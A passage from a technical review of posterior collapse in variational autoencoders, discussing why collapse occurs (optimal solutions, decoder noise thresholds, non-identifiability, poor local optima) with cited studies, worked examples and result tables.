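The claim that samples are uninformative can refer to four different kinds of information:

- **Information about one input.** The output for an encoded item helps to identify that item.
- **Information about the whole distribution.** A large collection of samples shows how common different items and combinations are in the training data.
- **Information about variety.** The samples cover the range of items in the training data without adding impossible ones.
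- **Information about steering.** Changing the code changes the output in a way that a user can learn and exploit.

For ten equal bits, full collapse has these effects:

| Information about | Factorised decoder, sampled | Autoregressive decoder, sampled | Either decoder, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The whole distribution | Single-position frequencies kept, dependence lost | Kept, if the decoder has learned the data well | Lost, except that one string may be a possible one |
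| Variety | Distorted, with 1,024 strings instead of 2 | Kept, under the same condition | Lost, with only one string |
| Steering through the code | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Even when the KL term is small but not zero, the latent code carries little information about an individual input. In *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders*, Prokhorov, Shareghi and colleagues (2019) trained text VAEs while holding the KL term close to a chosen value. They encoded pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh", and checked which sentence the decoder assigned a higher probability.

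With a KL term of 3 nats, the decoder gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one in 81% of simple pairs, regardless of which sentence's code it received. With 100 nats, it did so in all pairs when it received the grammatical sentence's code, but in only 23% when it received the ungrammatical sentence's code. The decoder at 3 nats had learned something about English grammar in general, but its ranking of the two sentences hardly depended on which one had been encoded.

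Losing control of the output through the latent code matters to anyone who wants to search the latent space for items with particular properties or generate variations on a given item. Pelsmaeker and Aziz sampled sentences from points on a straight path between the codes of two sentences. In the collapsed model, neighbouring points produced unrelated sentences about gold, bond prices and a stock index. After they retrained the model with a minimum on the KL term, a similar path began with sentences about a judge and moved gradually to legal filings and a dated letter.

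A user can still control a collapsed autoregressive decoder in one way, by fixing the first tokens and letting it continue, as with any language model. In the equal-bit example, setting the first bit to 1 produces a string of 1s. This controls the beginning of a string but cannot replace a code that describes a property of the whole item.

### Whether collapse reduces diversity

Entropy is a simple measure of diversity in the equal-bit example. The training data have an entropy of 1 bit. Samples from a collapsed autoregressive decoder can also have 1 bit, so collapse need not change diversity. Samples from the collapsed factorised decoder have 10 bits, far more than the data. Only the greedy outputs, which have 0 bits, fit Song and colleagues' statement that posterior collapse reduces diversity.

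The result for factorised decoders holds beyond this example. The entropies of the separate positions always add up to at least the entropy of the whole string, so a collapsed factorised decoder that matches the single-position frequencies never has less entropy than the training data. Any extra variety comes from combinations that are too common in the samples or should not occur at all, so a diversity score on its own could make the model look better than it is.

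The statement by Song and colleagues makes more sense for the image models they study. They assume a decoder that turns each code into one image and then adds independent noise to the pixels. Without the noise, the code is the only source of variation, as in greedy decoding, so a fully collapsed model produces the same image for every code. If half the training pictures were entirely black and half entirely white, that image would be uniformly grey. The description of a collapsed motion model as a deterministic predictor also fits models whose only randomness comes from the code.

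The measurements behind the diversity claim are weak, however. Song and colleagues compare models by their active units, KL terms and mutual information, which describe the codes rather than the range of the samples. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that diversity is low. They measured reconstruction accuracy and validity in their own collapsed model, which reproduced almost none of its inputs, although almost all the molecules it generated were valid.

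Prokhorov and colleagues tested diversity more directly. They generated 10,000 sentences from each of their models and measured repetition with self-BLEU, a score for how many word sequences the sentences share. They also trained a new language model on the generated sentences and measured its loss on sentences written by people, which is low if the samples contain useful information about real text. The table gives their results for models trained on Wikipedia, with sentences sampled at a nucleus threshold of 0.9.

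| KL term (nats) | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, sampled | Loss of the new model, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89.8 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.5 |

Under greedy decoding, the model with the smallest KL term repeated itself much more than the others. With nucleus sampling, the score showed no repetition, whatever the size of the KL term. The new language model learned about as much from samples at a KL term of 3 nats as from those at 15, and less from those at 100. Models trained on children's books and web text showed the same pattern.

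None of these models had collapsed completely, and the score was 0.0 in every case, so it cannot show small differences in variety. The new model's loss is stronger evidence, because samples that covered only a narrow part of the training text should have made that model worse at predicting the rest.

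## When ignoring the latent code is the best solution

In some VAEs, a collapsed model has the highest ELBO the networks can reach, so even a perfect optimiser would end in collapse. This can happen when the decoder can model the data on its own, or when the noise built into the decoder is larger than the variation in the data. In other cases, a solution that ignores the code has the same ELBO as solutions that use it.

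### The cost of using the code

Bowman and colleagues treated collapse in text models as an optimisation problem. In *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) argued that collapse can occur even when optimisation succeeds. They treated a VAE as a way to compress data. A sender transmits an item x to a receiver who has the same encoder, decoder and prior, and an ideal compression scheme uses −log₂ p bits for anything with probability p.

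1. The sender draws a code z from q(z|x) and transmits it, which takes −log₂ p(z) bits.
2. The sender transmits x, which takes −log₂ p(x|z) bits because the receiver already has z.
3. The receiver now has x and can work out q(z|x). If the sender used the bits of a second message as the source of randomness for choosing z, the receiver can recover that message, which contains −log₂ q(z|x) bits.

The last step is a refund, so the scheme is known as bits-back coding. (Codes are continuous, so the sender has to round them to a fine grid, but the extra cost of a finer grid in step 1 comes back in step 3.) The average net cost is the negative of the ELBO, which also equals

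$$H(x) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\|\,p(x)) + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)).$$

H(x) is the entropy of the data, which no compression scheme can avoid. The middle term measures how far the model's distribution is from the data, and the last term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the true posterior.

Suppose the decoder can match the data distribution without the code. If it ignores the code, the true posterior is the prior, which a Gaussian encoder can reproduce exactly, so both avoidable terms are zero. If it uses the code, the true posterior usually has a complicated shape that the encoder can only approximate, so the last term is positive and the ELBO is worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that a VAE encodes only the information that its decoder cannot model without the code. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) likewise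 concludes that a standard VAE with an autoregressive decoder uses its code only if the decoder's capacity is restricted enough.

The mismatch penalty also appears in real compression software. Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding*, note that the extra bits used by bits-back compressors exactly equal the divergence between the approximate and true posteriors. They show how to remove this excess in the limit by using tighter bounds on log p(x). The penalty for using a code therefore comes from the ELBO and a limited encoder, not from latent codes themselves.

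The argument assumes that the decoder can match the data without the latent code, and practical decoders may fall short of this. In Pelsmaeker and Aziz's experiments, text VAEs that used their latent codes predicted held-out sentences slightly better than a collapsed VAE with the same kind of decoder, so that decoder probably did not fully match the data on its own.

A factorised decoder is usually far from the limit, because only the code can represent dependence between positions. Melis and colleagues give this as the reason collapse is less common in image models that generate pixels independently given the code. Even so, the code need not describe everything. Suppose each training string has ten equal bits followed by an eleventh bit from a separate fair coin toss. Recording the eleventh bit in the code would save 1 bit in reconstruction but add at least 1 bit to the KL term, so it would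 not improve the objective.

### Equal ELBOs with different rates

Alemi and colleagues describe the same trade-off with two quantities. The rate R is the average KL term. The distortion D is the negative of the average reconstruction term, so the negative ELBO is D + R. They prove that

$$H(x) - D \;\le\; I(x;z) \;\le\; R.$$

It follows that D + R is at least H(x). With networks of unlimited capacity, the best models form a line on which D + R = H(x). At one end, R is zero and the decoder models the data without the code. At the other, D is zero and the code contains everything about the input. Along the line, each extra nat of rate reduces distortion by one nat, so the ELBO is constant and does not favor an informative code.

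The group demonstrated this on synthetic data generated from a hidden variable with two values, which carried 0.5 nats of information about each observation. Their networks were flexible enough either to ignore the latent code or to store all the information about the data in it, and they trained the prior as well. Ordinary ELBO training reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly with a rate of 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to reach a rate of 0.5 nats, it matched the data equally well and recovered the two hidden groups. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results. Because both solutions can have the same ELBO, training can end in the collapsed one, but this doesn't explain why ordinary training did so every time.

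Real models approximate the line only at low rates. Among the MNIST models described earlier, the collapsed one had a negative ELBO of 80.6 nats, close to the 80.3 nats of the model with a rate of 6.2 nats. The model with a rate of 156 nats had a negative ELBO of 161 nats. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, 14 models had negative ELBOs between 90.4 and 91.2 nats although their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats, so it is impossible to tell from the ELBOs alone which of these models used their codes.

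### ELBOs for strings of equal bits

The ten-bit strings, half of them all 0s and half all 1s, have an entropy of 1 bit, so no model can have a negative ELBO below 1 bit.

A collapsed factorised decoder gives every bit a probability of one half, so it needs 1 bit per position, or 10 bits in total. A collapsed autoregressive decoder reaches the minimum of 1 bit without using the latent code, because it needs 1 bit for the first position and none for the rest, where each bit repeats the one before.

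A model that uses its code perfectly also reaches the minimum. Suppose the decoder outputs all 1s for positive codes and all 0s for negative ones. The true posterior for the all-1 string is then the positive half of the Gaussian prior. If the encoder could output this half, the KL term would be 1 bit and the reconstruction loss would be zero.

However, a Gaussian encoder cannot output half a Gaussian. Suppose it uses a mean of 1 for the all-1 string, a mean of −1 for the all-0 string, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The KL term is then 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. The two distributions overlap slightly, so even the best decoder for this encoder gives some probability to the wrong string. This adds 0.09 bits to the reconstruction loss of an autoregressive decoder, all at the first position, whereas a factorised decoder incurs the same loss at each of the ten positions.

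| Model | KL term (bits) | Reconstruction (bits) | Negative ELBO (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised decoder, collapsed | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Autoregressive decoder, collapsed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either decoder, encoder that matches the true posterior | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Autoregressive decoder, Gaussian encoder in use | 1.18 | 0.09 | 1.27 |
| Factorised decoder, Gaussian encoder in use | 1.18 | 0.87 | 2.05 |

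An imperfect code is still far better than none for the factorised decoder, but with the autoregressive decoder it makes the ELBO 0.27 bits worse than it would be under collapse.

With a Gaussian encoder, the autoregressive model can return to 1 bit only if the encoder collapses. A negative ELBO of exactly 1 bit requires the model to match the data and the encoder to match the true posteriors, so the encoder's distributions for the two strings must average to the prior. Two different Gaussians never average to a Gaussian, so both must equal the prior. The same reasoning applies to any data with a finite number of different items. If the encoder and prior are Gaussian and the decoder can match the data without the latent code, collapse is the only optimum. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, also point out that collapse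 may be the only way for a Gaussian encoder to make its codes average to the prior.

### Decoder noise in a linear VAE

Collapse can also be optimal when the decoder is weak and the encoder matches the true posterior exactly. Lucas and colleagues show this with a linear VAE for continuous data. The decoder multiplies the code by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and adds Gaussian noise with the same variance s² to every coordinate. The encoder is also linear. At the optimum, this model is the same as probabilistic principal component analysis.

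The method describes data by perpendicular directions in which they vary without correlation. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, which is the variance of the data along it. If one latent dimension controls a direction with weight w, the model generates data with variance v = w² + s² along it. The average log-likelihood for that direction is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln 2\pi v + \frac{\lambda}{v}\right),$$

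which is highest when v = λ. But w² cannot be negative, so v cannot be smaller than s². If λ is larger than s², the best choice is w² = λ − s². Otherwise the noise alone already produces at least as much variance as the data have. Any use of the code would add more, so the best weight is zero and the dimension collapses.

Suppose the data have eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.25, the code has three dimensions and the noise variance is 0.5:

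| Eigenvalue | w² | Standard deviation of the code | KL term (nats) | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 1.04 | In use |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 | In use |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Collapsed |

The KL term of a dimension in use averages ½ ln(λ/s²), so it falls smoothly to zero as the noise variance s² approaches the eigenvalue λ. With a noise variance of 5, no eigenvalue exceeds the noise variance and the whole code collapses. Multiplying the KL term by a weight β has a similar effect, because it raises the threshold from s² to βs². With a noise variance of 0.5 and a weight of 3, the threshold is 1.5 and only the first dimension stays in use.

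Lucas and colleagues prove that, for the linear VAE, the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the log-likelihood, which contains no KL term. Collapse in this model therefore comes from the likelihood and the chosen noise variance, rather than from the KL term, which many researchers blame. Lucas and colleagues add that many public VAE implementations fix this variance at 1 throughout training.

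If training also fits the noise variance, the best value is the average eigenvalue of the directions that the code leaves out. With a two-dimensional code in the example, this is 0.25, and both dimensions stay in use. The group also tested a fixed noise variance on 1,000 MNIST images, setting it to the best value for 50 dimensions. Adding dimensions raised the likelihood up to about 200 dimensions and lowered it after that, as expected when the added directions have less variance than the noise.

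Their nonlinear networks followed this pattern only roughly. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, 81% of the dimensions collapsed when the noise variance was fixed at 10, 3% at 1, 33% at 0.1 and none at 0.01. Lower noise generally meant less collapse, but the 33% at 0.1 does not fit a simple threshold.

### Conditional and hierarchical models

*Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) extends the linear analysis to conditional VAEs, whose decoders receive extra information. Collapse then depends on the eigenvalues of the variation that remains after the best linear prediction from that information. Suppose a direction has a variance of 4 and the extra information explains 90% of it. The remaining variance is 0.4, which is below a noise variance of 0.5, so the dimension collapses, although it would be used without the extra information.

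The group tested this prediction on images of the digits 1, 7 and 9. Each model received the bottom left quarter of an image and generated the rest. The sum of the 16 largest remaining eigenvalues was 6.41 for the 1s, 13.42 for the 9s and 18.64 for the 7s. Collapse was most severe for the 1s and least severe for the 7s in both linear networks and two kinds of nonlinear network.

They also found that collapse depends on whether training can adjust the encoder's variances. On MNIST, they chose settings under which a linear VAE with a five-dimensional code needed only two dimensions. Three dimensions collapsed when the encoder could learn its variances, but none did when every variance was fixed at 1. With equal fixed variances, rotating the code can spread the two useful directions over all five dimensions without changing the ELBO. Counting the dimensions that haven't collapsed then overstates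 how many the model needs.

A hierarchical VAE has several codes in a chain. In the two-level version that Dang and colleagues studied, the decoder uses an upper code to predict a lower one and generates the item from the lower code. The objective has two KL terms. The first penalises the difference between the lower code from the encoder and its prediction from the upper code. The second penalises the difference between the upper code and its prior. Raising the weight of the second term makes the upper code more likely to collapse, as in an ordinary VAE. Raising the weight of the first makes collapse less likely, because it increases the reward for an upper code that predicts the lower one well. Experiments with nonlinear networks on MNIST agreed with both predictions. If the upper code collapses completely, the model becomes an ordinary VAE with a single code.

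### A threshold for nonlinear networks

Li and colleagues derived a condition for complete collapse that does not require linear networks. It applies to Gaussian decoders and states that the whole code collapses if

$$\beta s^2 > \lambda_{\max},$$

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the data. In the example with eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.25, complete collapse begins when βs² exceeds 4.

The derivation starts from a collapsed model, in which the decoder always outputs the average of the data, and covers every small change to the decoder's output and to the encoder's means and standard deviations. All such changes lower the ELBO above the threshold, but some raise it below the threshold, so training can move away from the collapsed model. Li and colleagues call this a phase transition, by analogy with the abrupt change when water freezes. The KL term is zero above the threshold and positive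 below it, and its slope jumps at the threshold.

They tested the condition in three settings:

| Data | Networks | Quantity varied | Predicted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Gaussian data with eight dimensions | Two hidden layers | Noise variance | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, reduced to 8 × 8 grey pixels | Two hidden layers | Noise variance | 23.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST, images of clothing | Convolutional | KL weight | 22.15 |

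In each case the KL term fell to about zero near the predicted value, and the average variances of the codes rose to 1. On the synthetic data, the linear formula ½ ln(λ/s²) also predicts the size of the KL term. For the four latent dimensions and a noise variance of 0.5, it gives a total of 1.09 nats, and the curve the group fitted to its results gives 1.11. The image results are the stronger test because the proof assumes Gaussian data and images are not Gaussian.

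The condition concerns only small changes, so it does not guarantee that collapse is the best solution. Suppose the data are single numbers, with 999 in every 1,000 equal to 0 and the other equal to 20. Their variance is about 0.4, so with a noise variance of 0.5 the condition predicts collapse. A collapsed decoder outputs the average, and its errors add about 0.40 nats per item to the loss. Now suppose the encoder outputs the prior for the zeros but a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 for the rare item, and the decoder outputs 20 for codes above 4.2 and 0 otherwise. The KL term and the remaining errors together add only about 0.03 nats per item. The rare item contributes little to the variance, but it is so far from the average that identifying it reduces the errors by more than it increases the KL term.

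These thresholds also do not apply directly to text or molecular strings, because a decoder that outputs token probabilities has no noise variance to compare with an eigenvalue.

### Codes that the data cannot identify

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a model with given parameter values and a given dataset, the true posterior equals the prior if and only if the latent code is non-identifiable, meaning that every code gives the data the same likelihood. This explains collapse without reference to the ELBO or the encoder. The proof is the Bayes' rule argument shown earlier for model-side collapse.

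Collapse therefore depends on the data as well as the model. In the earlier two-cluster example, the latent variable can record which cluster a point came from. If the same model is fitted to data from one cluster, it can fit perfectly by generating that cluster from both values of the variable, and the posterior collapses. Collapse can also happen without an encoder. Wang and colleagues computed posteriors for probabilistic principal component analysis with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses no encoder. As they raised the decoder's noise, the likelihood became flatter and the posterior approached the prior.

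The theorem is an equivalence, so it does not explain why training reaches parameters for which the code is non-identifiable. Sometimes they are simply among the best. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders*, give an example with a one-dimensional code:

$$x = \theta z + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim N(0, 1), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma_x^2 - \theta^2).$$

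The code contributes θ² to the variance of x and the noise contributes the remaining σₓ² − θ², so x has the same distribution for every θ² below σₓ². The true posterior is Gaussian, so the encoder can match it, and every such θ gives the same optimal ELBO. The mutual information between x and the code, however, is ½ ln(σₓ²/(σₓ² − θ²)). When σₓ² is 1, this is zero for θ = 0, 0.14 nats for θ = 0.5 and 0.83 nats for θ = 0.9. A better encoder would not make the optimal ELBO depend on θ, and neither would a weaker decoder, since this one is already linear.

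In practice, models that ignore the code tie only approximately with models that use it. On a set of texts from Yahoo, Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary VAE with one whose decoder gives a different distribution for every code. The ordinary VAE had a KL term of 0.0 nats and a held-out log-likelihood of −519.7, while the other had a KL term of 7.2 nats and a log-likelihood of −519.5. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary VAE nearly collapsed, with a KL term of 0.2 nats, and its log-likelihood was clearly worse, at −258.8 against −242.3 for the other model.

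A common objection is that the theorem covers only exact collapse. *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* calls defining collapse this way "clearly too restrictive", because the posterior and prior in real models are usually only nearly equal. Song and colleagues describe it as the strongest of the definitions they compare. With θ = 0.01 in the example above, the code is identifiable because every code gives a different distribution, but it carries only 0.00005 nats of information, so identifiability does not make a code useful. Wang and colleagues reply that the theorem still gives the right intuition, since a nearly constant likelihood leads to a posterior close to the prior. They also acknowledge that the theorem does not cover an encoder that collapses while the true posterior remains informative.

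### Effects on prior samples

When collapse is optimal because the decoder can match the data without the latent code, p(x) equals the data distribution, so prior samples are faithful if the decoder samples its tokens. When solutions tie in likelihood, as in the examples of Wang and colleagues and of Yacoby and colleagues, the collapsed solution generates exactly the same distribution as the others. However, non-identifiability alone does not guarantee good samples. The code of a collapsed factorised decoder is also non-identifiable, but when the data are equal-bit strings, almost all of the decoder's samples are impossible.

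Collapse caused by excessive decoder noise does damage prior samples. The table continues the linear example and shows the variance of the samples along each of the three directions. The last column gives the variances of the decoder's mean outputs, because people often display these without the noise.

| Setting | Dimensions in use | Variances of samples | Variances without the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
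| Training data | – | 4, 1, 0.25 | – |
| Noise 0.5, KL weight 1 | 2 | 4, 1, 0.5 | 3.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Noise 0.5, KL weight 3 | 1 | 3, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 0, 0 |
| Noise 5, KL weight 1 | 0 | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Learned noise of 0.25, two-dimensional code | 2 | 4, 1, 0.25 | 3.75, 0.75, 0 |

With a noise variance of 5, the samples form a round cloud that doesn't show which directions the data vary in most. Without the noise, every sample is the average of the data. With learned noise, the samples match the data's variance in every direction, including the one that the code leaves out.

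A KL weight above 1 harms samples in this model because it removes variation from the code that a linear decoder cannot represent in any other way. An autoregressive decoder can sometimes represent that variation without the code, as in Alemi and colleagues' collapsed model, which still generated good digits.

Avoiding collapse does not guarantee faithful samples either. In the equal-bit example, the factorised decoder with the Gaussian encoder uses its code, but about 27% of its prior samples mix 0s and 1s, because codes near zero give both values substantial probability at every position. The collapsed autoregressive decoder produces no such strings.

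The mismatch between the encoder and the true posterior can even give a worse model of the data a lower loss. Yacoby and colleagues constructed two-dimensional data for which the true posterior has correlated latent dimensions, while the encoder treats them as independent. The model that generated the data had a loss of 0.532. A model with a visibly different data distribution but a posterior that was easier to approximate had a loss of 0.196, so successful training would produce the model with less faithful samples.

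## When training collapses although a better solution exists

Gradient training changes a model in small steps, so it can stop at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the ELBO even though a very different set of parameters would raise it. A VAE can therefore collapse even when a model that uses its code would reach a higher ELBO. Proposed causes include an encoder that adapts too slowly, the depth of the networks, and the balance of gradients within each latent dimension.

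### How a training run reaches collapse

Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, trace collapse in models with autoregressive decoders to the start of training, when the codes are still poor but teacher forcing already supplies the true earlier tokens. A run can then go as follows:

1. The encoder starts with random weights, so its codes are mostly noise.
2. The decoder improves fastest by using the earlier tokens. After `CC(=`, for example, `O` is a good guess for many molecules, whatever the code.
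3. The KL term pushes the encoder towards the prior. A dimension with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8 costs 0.09 nats. If the decoder makes no use of that dimension, moving it to the prior saves the 0.09 nats and leaves reconstruction unchanged.
4. The reconstruction gradient reaches the encoder only through the decoder's response to the code. As that response weakens, so does the gradient that could make the codes more informative.

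Wu, Wang and Wang (2020), in *On the Encoder-Decoder Incompatibility in Variational Text Modeling and Beyond*, measured this gradient on Yelp reviews. It grew throughout training in an ordinary autoencoder, but in a VAE it rose slightly and then fell steadily. Their standard VAE still had a KL term of 7.2 nats on Yelp, so the gradient can fade without full collapse. It would also fade if training were approaching a collapsed solution that was optimal, so the measurement does not identify the cause.

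Random sampling of codes adds another pressure toward collapse. Melis and colleagues note that sampling makes the decoder's gradients noisy, and that the decoder can remove this noise by ignoring the code. Stochastic gradient descent also tends to settle where small parameter changes hardly affect the loss, which favours the less noisy solution. Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of the noise in a linear VAE, for which they could also compute the gradient exactly. On 1,000 MNIST images, training with the exact gradient was faster and ended with an ELBO about 11 nats better. This shows that noise can harm training, but not that it causes collapse.

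To test the effect of early training, Fu and colleagues trained VAEs with a two-dimensional code on ten short sequences. With a constant KL weight, the codes of different sequences stayed heavily mixed. When the weight rose gradually from zero, the codes formed ten clusters, though these were not cleanly separated. The final ELBOs were very similar, so in this example early training determined which of several solutions with nearly equal ELBOs the model reached.

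### An encoder that lags behind the model

He and colleagues start from the fact that the ELBO equals log p(x) minus the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. The encoder affects only the divergence, while the decoder affects both terms. Using the code may let the decoder raise log p(x), but it also moves the true posterior away from the prior, and the divergence grows if the encoder doesn't change to match. Suppose the true posterior for an item has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 while the encoder still outputs the prior. The divergence is 0.5 nats, whereas it would be zero if the encoder matched the true posterior. Using the code therefore lowers the ELBO unless it raises log p(x) by more than 0.5 nats.

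This would explain the synthetic run described earlier, in which the true posteriors spread out and then returned to the prior while the encoder's means stayed at zero. To test this, He and colleagues updated the encoder repeatedly before each decoder update until the ELBO had not improved for ten iterations, which usually took 30 to 100 updates. They returned to ordinary training once the mutual information on validation data stopped rising, usually within five epochs. On the synthetic data, the means of the true posteriors and the encoder's means now spread out together and ended roughly equal.

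They then trained VAEs with 32-dimensional codes and autoregressive decoders on two text datasets and on the Omniglot characters. The table gives averages over five runs. An active unit is a latent dimension whose encoder mean has a variance above 0.01 across the data. The loss is an estimate of −log p(x) on held-out items.

| Data | Training | KL term (nats) | Active units | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
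| Yahoo | Ordinary | 0.0 | 0 | 329.0 |
| Yahoo | Extra encoder updates | 5.6 | 8.0 | 328.2 |
| Yelp | Ordinary | 0.0 | 0 | 358.3 |
| Yelp | Extra encoder updates | 3.4 | 7.4 | 356.9 |
| Omniglot | Ordinary | 1.51 | 3.0 | 89.41 |
| Omniglot | Extra encoder updates | 2.51 | 5.6 | 89.05 |

The extra updates prevented full collapse on both text datasets and slightly improved the likelihood on all three datasets. An ordinary language model scored 328.0 on Yahoo, slightly better than the VAE with extra updates, and 358.1 on Yelp.

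In single runs on Yelp, increasing the number of encoder updates per decoder update from ten to thirty raised the KL term from 1.1 to 3.6 nats. Raising the encoder's learning rate to two, four or six times the decoder's still ended in collapse, and training became unstable at eight times or more. The encoder is not always slow, however. When He and colleagues started its means at a shared nonzero value, ordinary training quickly moved them back to zero.

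On Yahoo, the model with extra updates did slightly worse on the training objective than the collapsed model, with a negative ELBO of 329.8 nats against 329.1. Combining the extra updates with a gradually rising KL weight gave a better solution than either, at 328.4 nats. The rising weight alone gave a collapsed model at 328.8.

### Poor local minima in deep autoencoders

Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, argue that part of the problem would remain without the KL term. They distinguish five situations that researchers call posterior collapse:

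- The model leaves surplus latent dimensions unused, which is harmless.
- The decoder's noise variance is fixed at too large a value, or the KL weight is too high.
- The decoder learns a separate variance for each code. It can then shrink the variance around one training item towards zero, which raises that item's likelihood without limit, and cover all other items with a broad distribution.
- The decoder is flexible enough to model the data without the code.
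- Training stops at a poor local minimum of the loss, which here is the negative ELBO.

In all but the last of these, collapse is a property of the global optimum. Dai and colleagues concentrate on the poor local minima.

A linear decoder with a learned noise variance has no such minima, but they prove that a slightly nonlinear decoder can have one. Their example has two training points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a one-dimensional code. The decoder multiplies the code by a weight for each coordinate, replaces results between −α and α with zero, and moves the rest towards zero by α. With suitable weights, it can reconstruct both points perfectly.

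When the weights are near zero, however, changing them has almost no effect on the output. If α is 0.1 and the weights are 0.02, the output differs from zero only for codes beyond ±5, and fewer than one in a million draws from the prior lie there. Training that reaches this region can stay collapsed. The best noise variance is then 1, so prior samples form a round cloud centred on the origin. They have the same average and overall spread as the training data but are not concentrated at two separate points.

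In deep networks, a large noise variance can lead to collapse. When training fits this variance, its best value is the average squared reconstruction error. If an autoencoder reconstructs badly even without a KL term, the corresponding VAE will probably do no better, so its noise variance will be large. A large variance reduces the weight of reconstruction relative to the KL term. Dai and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of decoders, a fully collapsed model has the lower loss once the variance passes some finite value.

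Their experiments test the first step most directly. When they trained fully connected autoencoders with one to ten hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, the training error first fell with depth and then rose. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 photographs and residual networks on four image datasets showed the same pattern. The deeper networks could represent everything the shallower ones could, so their higher training error points to a failure of optimisation. In VAEs trained on CelebA faces, deeper networks had more encoder standard deviations close to 1. This links depth with collapse but does not establish that poor reconstruction caused it.

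Lucas and colleagues found other evidence of local optima in image VAEs. They trained VAEs on MNIST with a learned noise variance and varied its starting value. With a starting value of 10, 74% of dimensions collapsed, compared with 23% for a starting value of 0.01, although the final variances were similar (1.32 and 1.19). The run with less collapse had the worse ELBO, −1031 against −1022, so training can stop with too little collapse as well as too much.

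The depth argument fits text models less well. In *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text*, Li, He and colleagues (2019) trained the same networks on the Penn Treebank with and without the KL term. The reconstruction loss was 70.4 nats without the term and 101.3 nats with it, when the VAE collapsed. These networks could learn to reconstruct well, so a failure of the underlying autoencoder cannot explain the collapse.

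### Opposing gradients in one latent dimension

In *λ-VAE*, Girum Demisse analyses the standard deviation σ that the encoder gives one latent dimension. The slope of the ELBO with respect to σ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{ELBO}}{\partial \sigma} = g + \frac{1}{\sigma} - \sigma.$$

Here g is the reconstruction gradient, which measures how the reconstruction term changes as the noise σ increases. Noise normally makes reconstruction worse, so g is negative and pushes σ down. The other two terms come from the KL divergence and push σ up towards 1. The dimension stays active only if the two balance at a σ below 1. At σ = 0.5, for example, the upward push is 1.5, so g must be −1.5.

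Demisse calls it "gradient imbalance" when g shrinks faster than the pressure from the KL term, which is about 2(1 − σ) close to σ = 1. If the size of g is proportional to (1 − σ)^α and α is greater than 1, the KL term dominates near σ = 1, and a dimension that comes close enough will collapse. If α is less than 1, g dominates and the dimension moves away from collapse. In a linear VAE whose decoder has adapted to its encoder, α equals 1, and comparing g with the KL pressure gives the noise threshold from the previous section.

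According to the paper, collapse is the only stable point when α is greater than 1, but this also requires g to be weak at smaller values of σ. Suppose the size of g is c(1 − σ)². With c = 2, the KL term is stronger than g at every σ below 1, so every run collapses. With c = 10, there is a second stable point at σ = 0.13. Runs that start with σ below 0.77 settle there, and the rest collapse. A better starting value can therefore prevent collapse when c = 10 but not when c = 2.

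Demisse argues that autoregressive decoders have an α far above 1. As the code becomes noisier, such a decoder can rely on earlier tokens or pixels instead, so its response to the code falls quickly. The evidence is indirect because Demisse did not measure α in either of the models compared. In a VAE with a 512-dimensional code for CIFAR-10 photographs, 173 dimensions collapsed when the decoder treated pixels as independent, and 378 collapsed when it was autoregressive.

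Another measurement fits the theory less well. An active dimension should settle where g and the KL pressure are equal in size, so that their ratio is 1. On CIFAR-10, the ratio that best separated active from collapsed dimensions was about 0.006. Demisse attributes the difference to training the encoder and decoder together, which the equation for a single dimension leaves out.

The paper's other proposed cause is an "information gap", the information lost between the encoder's outputs and the noisy draw that the decoder receives. If S is the variance of the encoder's means across the data, the draw contains about

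$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{S}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

nats of information about the input. When the codes have an overall variance of 1, as under the prior, S is 1 − σ² and the formula becomes −ln σ. This gives 0.69 nats at σ = 0.5, 0.11 nats at σ = 0.9 and nothing at σ = 1. As σ rises, the decoder has less to lose by ignoring the code. That weakens g, which lets σ rise further.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret on its own because, as with the passive dimensions described earlier, tiny differences between the encoder's means could identify the inputs even if the noise completely hid those differences. The paper also describes the gap as algebraically equivalent to the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior, but in full collapse the mismatch is zero while the gap equals all the information in the encoder's outputs.

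### Telling the explanations apart

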